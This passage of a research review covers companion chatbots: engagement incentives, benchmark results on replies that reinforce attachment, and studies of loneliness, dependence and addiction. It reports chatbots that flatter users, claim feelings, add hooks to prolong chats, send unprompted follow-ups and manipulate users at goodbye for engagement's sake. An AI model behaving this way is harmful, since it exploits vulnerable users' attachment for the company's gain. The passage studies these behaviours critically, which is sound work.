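Notifications bring people back, and some chatbots now send messages without being prompted. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to do this. A chatbot could follow up within 14 days of a conversation if the person had sent it at least five messages, and it would stop if the person ignored the first follow-up. Such messages can be welcome. If Ruth asks for a reminder to rehearse on Thursday, the notification helps her do what she planned. A message asking how she is feeling, sent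 because she has been away for a week, is more likely meant to get her using the chatbot again for the company's benefit.

### Who gains from a longer conversation?

Each reply uses computing power that the company pays for, so the company doesn't always gain when people talk more. This table compares a light user, who gets 500 replies a month, with a heavy user, who gets 5,000, assuming each reply costs half a cent. The prices are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures.

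| How the company earns money | Monthly result from a light user | Monthly result from a heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 a month | $17.50 profit | $5 loss |
| Adverts worth 0.8 cents per reply | $1.50 profit | $15 profit |
| Credits at one cent per reply | $2.50 profit | $25 profit |
| Free, with no adverts | $2.50 loss | $25 loss |

A company that sells advertising or credits earns money from every extra reply, so it gains from long conversations. Under a flat subscription, extra replies add costs but no income. Subscribers who never open the app tend to cancel, though, so the company benefits most when people return regularly for short conversations. A free service without adverts loses money on every reply, but its owner may accept this to attract future subscribers, impress investors or collect conversations for training.

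Most companion apps make money in several ways. De Freitas and colleagues report that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts at the time of their study, and that all the apps except Flourish sold premium extras. They also report that sessions in the industry last as long as those of video games but that many users leave over time, so companies have an obvious reason to care about goodbyes. Adverts don't predict manipulation very well in their data, though. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai had the lowest of the five.

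### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they finished what they came to do. It also tracked whether people returned each day, week or month, as a sign that they found the product useful. When it announced plans to test adverts in January 2026, it repeated that it did not optimise for time spent. The following month, Anthropic promised to keep adverts out of Claude, saying they would create an incentive to increase use. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, which makes that promise easier to keep.

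Reporting suggests that return visits matter a lot to OpenAI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in testing were more likely to come back each day. It also reported that in October the head of ChatGPT had set staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Neither report contradicts OpenAI's statement about time spent. But a count of daily users doesn't distinguish people who find ChatGPT useful from people who depend on its reassurance.

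Chai has been more open about training its companion app for engagement. In the experiments described earlier, its researchers set out to keep people talking and coming back, and they presented the results as a success.

### How do current models score?

*INTIMA* tests whether models encourage companionship. It uses 368 messages of the kind that attached users write, based on 53 detailed accounts from Reddit. A model answers each message once, and a second model judges the answer. An answer counts as reinforcing companionship if the model flatters the user, pretends to have feelings, tries to prolong the chat or claims to be better than human company. It counts as keeping a boundary if the model declines to act human or directs the user to friends or professionals.

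The test's *AI-Companionship Leaderboard* gives the share of answers that reinforced companionship. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest average, at 59.5%, and Google's Gemma-3 the highest, at 95.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 80.5%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers' main conclusion is that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable. The leaderboard supports this for some models but not others. When users disclosed personal struggles, 91.7% of Claude's answers reinforced companionship, the highest of its four category scores, while Phi-4's figure was 35.7%, its lowest. A high score is not always a bad sign. In this category, Claude told one anxious user that it was "completely okay to not be okay", which many people would consider ordinary kindness.

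*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a test published in November, examines how chatbots respond when a user keeps pushing, which a single reply can't show. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 play four characters, including a recently widowed retiree and a married novelist. Each character began with an ordinary request. In some conversations, the character then treated the chatbot as more and more human, expressed growing affection, came to depend on it, or did all three. In others, the character did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models, and two other models scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). The table gives the average scores from the model the researchers treat as the primary judge.

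| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| An older fast Grok model | 0.99 |

These averages look mild because they include the conversations without any pressure. When a character pushed in all three ways at once, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash ended above 1.5, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, so the company's training choices probably matter more than the model's capability.

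The primary judge was the same Claude model that played the users, so it may have been biased when it scored Claude best. The other judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order but gave far fewer zeros. The worst model's score was seven times the best model's with Claude as judge, but only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between models.

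The ranking of chatbots has changed with newer models. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, a third of them taken from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest rewritten from them. It checked the replies for nine faults, including flattery, hiding that the chatbot is an AI, and hooks that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Grok 3 had the highest rate of faults, at 67.3% of checks. Grok 4.7, released 19 months later in September 2026, had the lowest, at 13.8%. The rate for Claude Opus models fell only slightly between February and September, from 30.8% to 28.6%, and the rate for open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60%.

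These rates are higher than people would see in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already produced faults in older models. But whatever first caused Grok's strong tendency to bond with people, its developer removed most of it in under two years, so a company that leaves such tendencies in place for long is to some extent choosing to keep them.

All these tests cover only the text of a reply. Huang and colleagues also ask companies, in their guidelines, to avoid excessive notifications and support time limits. Their test cannot check either, so an app could pass it and still send its users six notifications a day.

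## Does chatbot use make people lonelier or more dependent?

None of those tests can show how a month of such replies affects the person reading them. Researchers have to follow people over time to learn that, and what they find depends a good deal on how long they do it. Loneliness can mean a momentary feeling, which a phone call may lift, or a lasting sense of having less closeness than one wants. Ruth could feel less alone at half past nine, after telling ChatGPT about her sister, and still be just as lonely in the spring.

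### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and his colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways and asked how lonely they felt before and after. The table gives the average loneliness ratings on a 100-point scale.

| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
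| Talking with a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot helped about as much as another person did, though that person was a stranger who had signed up through the same website. De Freitas and his colleagues attribute the relief partly to feeling heard. Loneliness fell most among people who wrongly thought they were talking to a human, but they were an unusual group, because the analysis excludes the 63% of people the researchers tried and failed to fool. Loneliness also fell among the YouTube viewers, so a chatbot may not be much better than a good video. With only 37 viewers, that drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

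In a second experiment, each day for a week, 314 people talked for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The chatbot users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before the chats to 30.7 after them, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. After chatting, they were also about five points less lonely than the comparison group.

That relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, and slightly faster among the people who didn't use the chatbot (1.4 points a day, compared with 0.9). De Freitas and his colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt caring. If each chat had made people a little less lonely permanently, loneliness should have declined faster in the chatbot group.

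### Three weeks or more, with a comparison group

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a longer trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to talk with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in aspects of social health such as a sense of belonging and enjoyment of other people's company. But with just under 80 people in each group, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a difference half that size.

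The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not after three. This could mean that the chats made them more interested in company or left them unsatisfied.

In Guingrich and Graziano's study, people who began with a stronger desire for company saw Replika as more human (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human said it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends (0.52), mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that chatbots affect people's social lives through anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in something that isn't human.

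A sceptical reader might doubt that these figures support that conclusion, because nobody assigned people to see Replika as human.

An enthusiastic participant might simply give high ratings to both questions. The control group offers some support for this reading. People in it attributed a little mind even to the word games, and those who attributed more also reported a larger effect on their relationships (0.33). And people who saw Replika as more human scored no differently on the separate measure of social health.

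*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in China that found a more lasting benefit. College students with severe loneliness talked with Replika and were less lonely after one, three and five months. These students had more room to improve than Guingrich and Graziano's volunteers, which may explain the different results. They were also likely to improve somewhat without help, because people tend to enter such studies at a low point.

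### When everyone in a trial uses a chatbot

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effect of any of the assigned conditions.

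The trial can't show whether ChatGPT itself affected loneliness, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. The groups would have ended up equally lonely whether four weeks of ChatGPT, however people used it, had made everyone three points lonelier, three points less lonely, or neither. Changes in loneliness over the month can't settle the question either, because they may have other causes. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* notes that a group without ChatGPT would have helped rule out seasonal shifts in mood, for example, and De Freitas's comparison group grew less lonely without using a chatbot.

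People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not how long people used ChatGPT. Someone who had a miserable month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or an AI.

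| Assigned conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones more likely, as happened with Vera and Claude. They think it begins when an AI's support is better than people expected. This fits De Freitas's 15-minute experiment, where people expected to feel lonelier after using the chatbot (43.6) than they actually did (34.5).

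A changed preference does not amount to dependence. Someone who finds a good physiotherapist may stop asking friends about a sore back without needing the physiotherapist to cope. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that what people say they prefer may not match what they do. But the change happened with an ordinary version of ChatGPT and five minutes of use a day, so it is relevant to more people than devoted users of companion apps.

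### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep eating crisps after they stop tasting good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot that tries to build a relationship can separate wanting from liking.

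A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest in the user. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, by adding or subtracting different amounts of that direction while the model wrote. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned these versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked with them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half the participants, also chosen at random, discussed emotional and personal topics, and the others discussed British politics.

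The table shows both effects in points out of 100. The figures are averages over the month, except those in the last row, which Kirk and colleagues measured at the end. The first column of figures compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm rather than cold | Personal rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
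| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and slowly came to like the cold ones. Over the same weeks, people grew sadder about their conversations ending. This sadness rose faster with the warm versions, so at least one sign of wanting them increased even as people liked them less.

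Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked with the chatbot only once, a month earlier. But people also said goodbye quite often to the coldest version, so the test measures more than affection.

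Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of people, a pattern they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. That implies a rate of roughly 25% with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones, so most of the people who showed it would probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. The difference was larger when warmth was combined with personal topics, with one extra person in 11 showing the pattern.

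Despite all this, the warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (differences of 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations). People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. With a gap that small, a random person from the personal group would be worse off than a random person from the political group about 52% of the time. The personal group was no worse off than the people who had only one conversation. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the personal group missed a benefit more than it suffered a harm.

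Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked with the moderately warm version. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because it claimed experiences that no program could have had. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warmth of the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the neutral version to the moderately warm one.

In both four-week trials, personal conversations made people more inclined to take their problems to an AI. Fang and colleagues detected no effect of conversation type on dependence, while Kirk and colleagues found a clear effect on reliance. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because reliance is milder than dependence and includes acting on the chatbot's advice. Kirk and colleagues also had about 1,000 people for each type of topic, three times as many as Fang and colleagues, so they could detect smaller differences.

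### Why lonely users don't prove that chatbots cause loneliness

Most studies of ordinary chatbot use find that people who seek company from chatbots are lonelier or less happy than other people. This could be because lonely or unhappy people are more likely to turn to chatbots, even if chatbots do them no harm.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely. Chatbots have no effect on loneliness there, but 30% of the lonely adults use them for company, compared with 10% of everyone else.

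| | Use a chatbot for company | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 60 | 140 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 |
| Share who are lonely | 43% | 16% |

A survey would find that users were more than two and a half times as likely to be lonely as non-users. If chatbots then helped 15 of the 60 lonely users stop being lonely, the survey would still find that 32% of users were lonely, about twice the rate among non-users. A helpful product can look harmful when the people who need it most are more likely to use it, just as hospitals can look harmful because their patients are much sicker than people at home.

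Random assignment avoids this because a coin toss puts about the same share of lonely people in each group. Following people over time also helps, but not as much. For example, a man whose friends are moving away one by one might start using Replika after the first leaves. By the next survey, two more have left and he is lonelier. His chatbot use came before the increase in loneliness but didn't cause it.

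### Disclosure and well-being on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The paper's measure of well-being covers life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

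11.8% of users said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who gave companionship as their main reason had lower well-being, and the association (−0.48) was about as large as the one for being single (−0.47). It also appeared when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions or chat histories, so it doesn't depend on how people answered one question.

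More surprisingly, among users who mainly wanted companionship, those who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots had lower well-being, by about 0.30 for each standard deviation of disclosure. Telling people about oneself usually goes with closeness and better well-being, and among those who used chatbots mainly for other reasons, more disclosure did go with slightly higher well-being (0.08 for each standard deviation). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that the researchers suspect several causes, including that a chatbot cannot share anything personal in return.

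Reverse causation seems at least as likely here. Zhang and colleagues found that 60.8% of the conversations in which people disclosed most involved emotional distress, and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state have more painful things to disclose, and they would have low well-being whether or not they told a chatbot. The researchers offer this explanation themselves. The reversal also depends on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason, and it was not significant when the researchers classified users by their descriptions instead.

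Unlike in the MIT trial, more intensive use in this study went with higher well-being across all users. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, well-being hardly varied with intensity (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The gap between these users and the others widens with intensity because the others score higher.

People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, and there was no sign that getting it made up for the missing relationships. Stanford HAI adds that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, but the paper's main regression shows the opposite. People with small networks had lower well-being overall, yet the heavier users among them reported higher well-being than the lighter users, and this difference was larger than among people with many friends.

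### What larger and longer observations add

OpenAI analyzed ordinary ChatGPT use in a study that MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing* lists alongside the trial. Software searched more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, and over 4,000 users answered a survey. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions with general-purpose chatbots. An average over all users could therefore hide a large effect on a few. OpenAI's analysis cannot show whether the heavy use or the dependence came first.

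Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people for a year to try to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, given four months apart. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, including companionship and advice on life decisions.

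People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. Those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated four months later, so isolation and chatbot use seemed to reinforce each other. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict becoming less connected.

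The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, which depends on a single question about isolation. A bad day can more easily distort the answer to one question, though that question may also pick up changes that a more stable measure misses. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as breakups and moving house, which rules out some alternative explanations, but not the possibility that people gradually lost touch with friends. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn call the analyses exploratory and urge caution.

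*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined interviews with a quasi-experiment, a method that approximates a trial using data on choices people made for themselves, in this case from Reddit. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, users found support in their companions, yet their language showed more signs of distress over two years. A four-week trial could miss this kind of harm. However, the same pattern would also appear if people often took up a companion as their lives were getting worse, and researchers can only adjust for troubles that people have posted about.

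### Better moods and weaker friendships

A chatbot could improve people's mental health while weakening their ties to others. If Ruth had felt entirely better after her twenty minutes with ChatGPT, she might have had less reason to ring her sister.

Petrova (2026), in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, describes a study by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria that seems to support the title's claim. They asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and talking to a chatbot. Students who read about an empathetic chatbot expected better psychological well-being but weaker social connection than those who read about a less empathetic one. In a second experiment with 350 students, both effects were larger when students imagined the chatbot sitting in the room with them through augmented reality.

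The headline's "destroy" is much too strong, because nobody in either experiment talked to a chatbot or lost touch with a friend. The students predicted their own feelings, which people do badly even over 15 minutes, as De Freitas's participants showed. Gupta and her colleagues also read online posts in which some users admitted neglecting friends for a chatbot. Those posts are better evidence that some people do this, but they don't show how often it happens. Trials that measured people's social lives had mixed results. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that in the MIT trial, ChatGPT use was associated with less contact with other people, especially among those who chatted longest, but that the type of conversation the researchers assigned made no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on social health.

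### Dose, user or design?

The amount of use is the most popular explanation for why some people do worse, but it is also the least well tested. The trials assigned between five and 15 minutes a day, while the people researchers worry about may talk to a chatbot for hours. The MIT trial and the Character.AI survey differ on whether heavy users do better or worse, probably in part because they measured different things. Fang and colleagues looked at how much people used ChatGPT, while Zhang and colleagues' intensity score also reflects how proud people are of using chatbots. Someone who writes stories on Character.AI every evening and enjoys it could therefore score high.

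Differences between users explain more of the variation in loneliness than usage does. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and accounted for about half of the variation in their loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low moods), the size of people's social networks and problematic use predicted loneliness, but usage did not directly predict it. Problematic use already includes damage to other parts of life, so it partly describes the problem instead of explaining it.

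The best causal evidence on dependence is about the chatbot's design and what people discuss with it, because Kirk and colleagues assigned both at random. Warmth made people sadder to lose the chatbot, and personal topics made them rely on it more. Neither made them measurably lonelier within a month. Most of the trials used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer chatbots may have stronger effects in either direction.

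To test the effect of heavy use, researchers could find people who already spend six hours a day with a chatbot such as Replika and pay a random half of them to cut down for a month. Economists have done something similar with Facebook, paying people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. If heavy use makes these people lonely, those who cut down should become less lonely. If they only miss the chatbot, it was probably helping them or they had come to need it, and the researchers would have to keep following them to find out which.

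## Can chatbot use be an addiction, and who is seriously harmed?

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) defines addiction as repeatedly failing to control a behaviour and continuing it despite significant harm. By that definition, someone who has deleted Replika four times, keeps reinstalling it and is failing a course is addicted, not just a heavy user. No medical manual lists chatbot addiction as a diagnosis, but that is weak evidence against it, since people gambled compulsively long before psychiatrists had a name for it.

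### What people who feel addicted describe

The most detailed accounts come from Reddit, where two teams looked for Griffiths's six components of addiction. Of the 334 entries that Shen and colleagues analysed, 197 described at least one symptom. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17.

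| Component | Shen and colleagues: share of the 197 entries with symptoms | Namvarpour and colleagues: most common sign, as a share of all 318 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55% | Feeling attached to the bots, 13.5% |
| Conflict | 32% | Frustration with one's own use, 18.9% |
| Relapse | 23% | Quitting and coming back, 4.7% |
| Withdrawal | 19% | Being upset by changes to the app, 6.9% |
| Mood modification | 14% | Using the app to feel better, 4.1% |
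| Tolerance | Not found in the usual sense | Casual use that became serious, 4.1% |

The two columns have different denominators, so the higher figures in the first don't mean that adults are worse off than teenagers.

Some of these accounts strongly suggest a loss of control. One person reinstalled the app every time they deleted it, and wrote that doing anything else made their chest hurt. A teenager skipped classes to chat. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in one week, which left 79 hours for sleep, school and everything else.

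Shen and colleagues sorted the entries they could classify into three types. The largest, with 125 entries, was escapist roleplay, in which people became so absorbed in invented worlds that they neglected their real lives. Another 86 described a bond with a companion. These writers more often had trouble managing their emotions (36% of those with symptoms, compared with 17% for roleplay). One of them remembered crying over the time spent on "something imaginary". The remaining 13 described endless questioning, in which people asked a chatbot one question after another and told themselves they were being productive.

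The findings on tolerance seem to conflict. Shen and colleagues saw people open more conversations or bring the chatbot new kinds of problem, but didn't see them needing ever more hours. Namvarpour and colleagues did report tolerance, but most of their examples describe use that began as a joke or a pastime and then grew. Nearly every hobby grows this way, and it may simply be because the person likes it. Only five of the teenagers' posts were about an increase in use as such, so the evidence for tolerance is thin in both studies.

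Neither study can show how common these problems are. Both teams searched for posts containing words such as "addiction" and "obsessed", so they mostly missed people who use chatbots happily and have no reason to post about it. An addiction rate estimated from these posts would therefore be too high.

### The case against the label

Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux argue in *People are not becoming “AIholic”* that evidence of impairment and lost control is missing, and a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues found no proof of a distinct behavioural addiction. Neither conclusion means that nobody is addicted. Bursa's *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive*, a newspaper summary of the first paper, wrongly presents a lack of good evidence as a finding that chatbots are not addictive.

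Shen and colleagues offer their 334 Reddit entries as part of the missing evidence. The entries help because they include first-hand accounts of neglected schoolwork and failed attempts to quit. An entry comes closest to the definition in *Brainrot* if it describes both conflict with the rest of life and relapse. Conflict appeared in 63 entries and relapse in 45, so at most 45 entries (13%) described both. The true share among these writers may be higher, since people don't usually list every symptom in a Reddit post. But nobody checked whether the chatbot was the reason a writer's grades fell.

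Withdrawal is the symptom most open to another explanation. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, compares users' distress when Replika removed erotic roleplay to withdrawal. But people also feel grief, anger and longing when a dog dies, and we don't call that addiction. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a substitute helps. A smoker who has run out will usually take any brand of cigarette, while a grieving owner doesn't want just any dog. Some of the teenagers who lost a favourite character tried similar apps and still missed the old one, so "attachment" seems the better word for what they felt.

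Much of the dispute is about whether chatbot use is the problem or a symptom of another. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. If that holds up, treating a user's depression may do more good than taking away the app. It wouldn't rule out addiction, though, since many compulsive gamblers were depressed before they began, and gambling still made their lives worse.

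### How a questionnaire can turn reliance into a symptom

Most research on chatbot addiction uses questionnaires, not Reddit posts. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes how researchers have borrowed criteria from gaming, social media and general internet use. But a question that makes sense for a game can mean something else for a tool. Sun and colleagues wrote a nine-question scale based on the criteria for gaming disorder. The table paraphrases four of its questions.

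| In the past year, have you... | Symptom | An ordinary reason to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| often felt insecure when you couldn't use AI? | Withdrawal | The service was down before a deadline |
| regularly hidden your use from others? | Deception | Your boss disapproves of AI |
| often found it hard not to use AI during another activity? | Preoccupation | It would have finished the task in a minute |
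| regularly used AI to take your mind off your problems? | Escape | You like making up stories after a bad day |

Ruth could truthfully say yes to all four. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, proposes a diagnosis of gaming disorder for people who meet five of nine criteria. If Ruth also wished she had more time to try things out with ChatGPT, she might reach five even if nothing in her life had gone wrong.

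Sun and colleagues know about this risk, so they use the term "problematic use" rather than addiction. Their results suggest that the scale measures more than enthusiasm. Scores correlated only weakly with how often people used AI each day (0.12) and more strongly with how much they dwelt on their own feelings (0.40). Among personal traits, symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the strongest correlation with scores (0.52). Some of that correlation may come from similar wording, because the ADHD checklist covers being easily distracted and the AI scale covers being distracted by thoughts of AI.

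The question about serious problems at school or work from spending too much time on AI, which was the closest to real impairment, had the lowest average of the nine (1.60). The question about finding it hard not to use AI had the highest (2.70). Adding all nine answers into one score hides that difference. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) notes that the leading social media questionnaires also borrow from substance use disorders and produce a single total, and that recent evidence casts doubt on this approach.

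### Is it like gaming disorder?

Sun and colleagues conclude that problematic AI use resembles one form of gaming disorder, in which people play more to escape anxiety and low mood than to win. Feeling emotionally connected to AI predicted being in their highest-scoring group, but believing that AI was competent did not. Withdrawal, tolerance and conflict were closely tied to the other symptoms, as they are in studies of gaming.

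The resemblance is partly a product of the method. Sun and colleagues began with the criteria for gaming disorder, so they were likely to find something that resembled it. Similarly, someone who examined patients with colds using a flu checklist would probably conclude that a cold is a mild form of flu. The finding about emotional connection is more informative because it could have turned out otherwise.

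Gaming disorder offers a stricter standard. The World Health Organization recognises it when a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing despite the harm, typically for a year. If the same standard were applied to chatbots, Ruth would not meet it, but the person who keeps reinstalling Replika probably would. Almost no study of chatbots has followed people closely enough to apply this standard.

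### How common is problematic use?

Across two samples of adults in China and the United States, Sun and colleagues placed between 5% and 10% of people in a high-risk group. In the second sample, this group contained 140 of 1,426 people. Their figures imply that it included 15% of the Americans and 4% of the Chinese participants. The gap could reflect real differences, or people in one country could be more willing to choose extreme answers. Because the method sorts people by their answers, some group will always score highest, even if no one in it is unwell.

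Other questionnaires give very different results. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. That share is too large for the questionnaire to be identifying a disorder.

Even a fairly accurate questionnaire can greatly overestimate how common a rare problem is. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 users have lost control of their use and are suffering as a result. A questionnaire that correctly identifies nine of them but also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people, would put the rate at 5.9% instead of 1%. Only about 15% of the people it flagged (9 of 59) would have the problem. The true rate of serious trouble could therefore be much lower than Sun and colleagues' range.

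Companies have better data but have published little of it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. The figure is far below 5%, but it measures something different, because OpenAI looked for signs in a single week's conversations. A student who stays up until four every night talking to ChatGPT may never mention it in the chat. Nobody outside the company can check the estimate, and it doesn't cover companion apps, where attachment is probably more common.

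Serious loss of control therefore seems to affect a small minority of users, but nobody knows whether the share is one in twenty or one in a thousand. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, so even one in a thousand would be over a million people.

Chalkidis and Søgaard's main complaint is that AI researchers have hardly studied the problem. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking or mental health. Across the four years they searched, only two papers dealt with addiction. Psychologists publish elsewhere, so these counts understate the total research, but the people who build and test models mostly attend these conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard want developers and regulators to treat addiction as a recognised risk of AI now, though they acknowledge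 that nobody has good data on its extent. The lack of data is a strong reason to start measuring addiction, but it gives less support for assuming that addiction is widespread.

### Who is at higher risk?

Loneliness may matter more in addiction among people who want a companion than among AI users in general. It came up in 23 of Shen and colleagues' entries, mostly in connection with companions. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps in which loneliness and fear of other people's judgement both predicted addiction scores. But Sun and colleagues found only a modest correlation with loneliness (0.24), and loneliness did not help predict people's risk group once they had accounted for traits such as stress and ADHD symptoms.

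Shen and colleagues cite earlier studies that link problematic use to low self-esteem and to attachment anxiety, a persistent fear that the people one loves will leave. Someone with that fear can easily find a chatbot appealing because it always answers at once, whereas a boyfriend who takes three hours to reply may be busy or may be losing interest. The relief of an instant answer may also keep the person from learning that most late replies are not a sign of lost interest.

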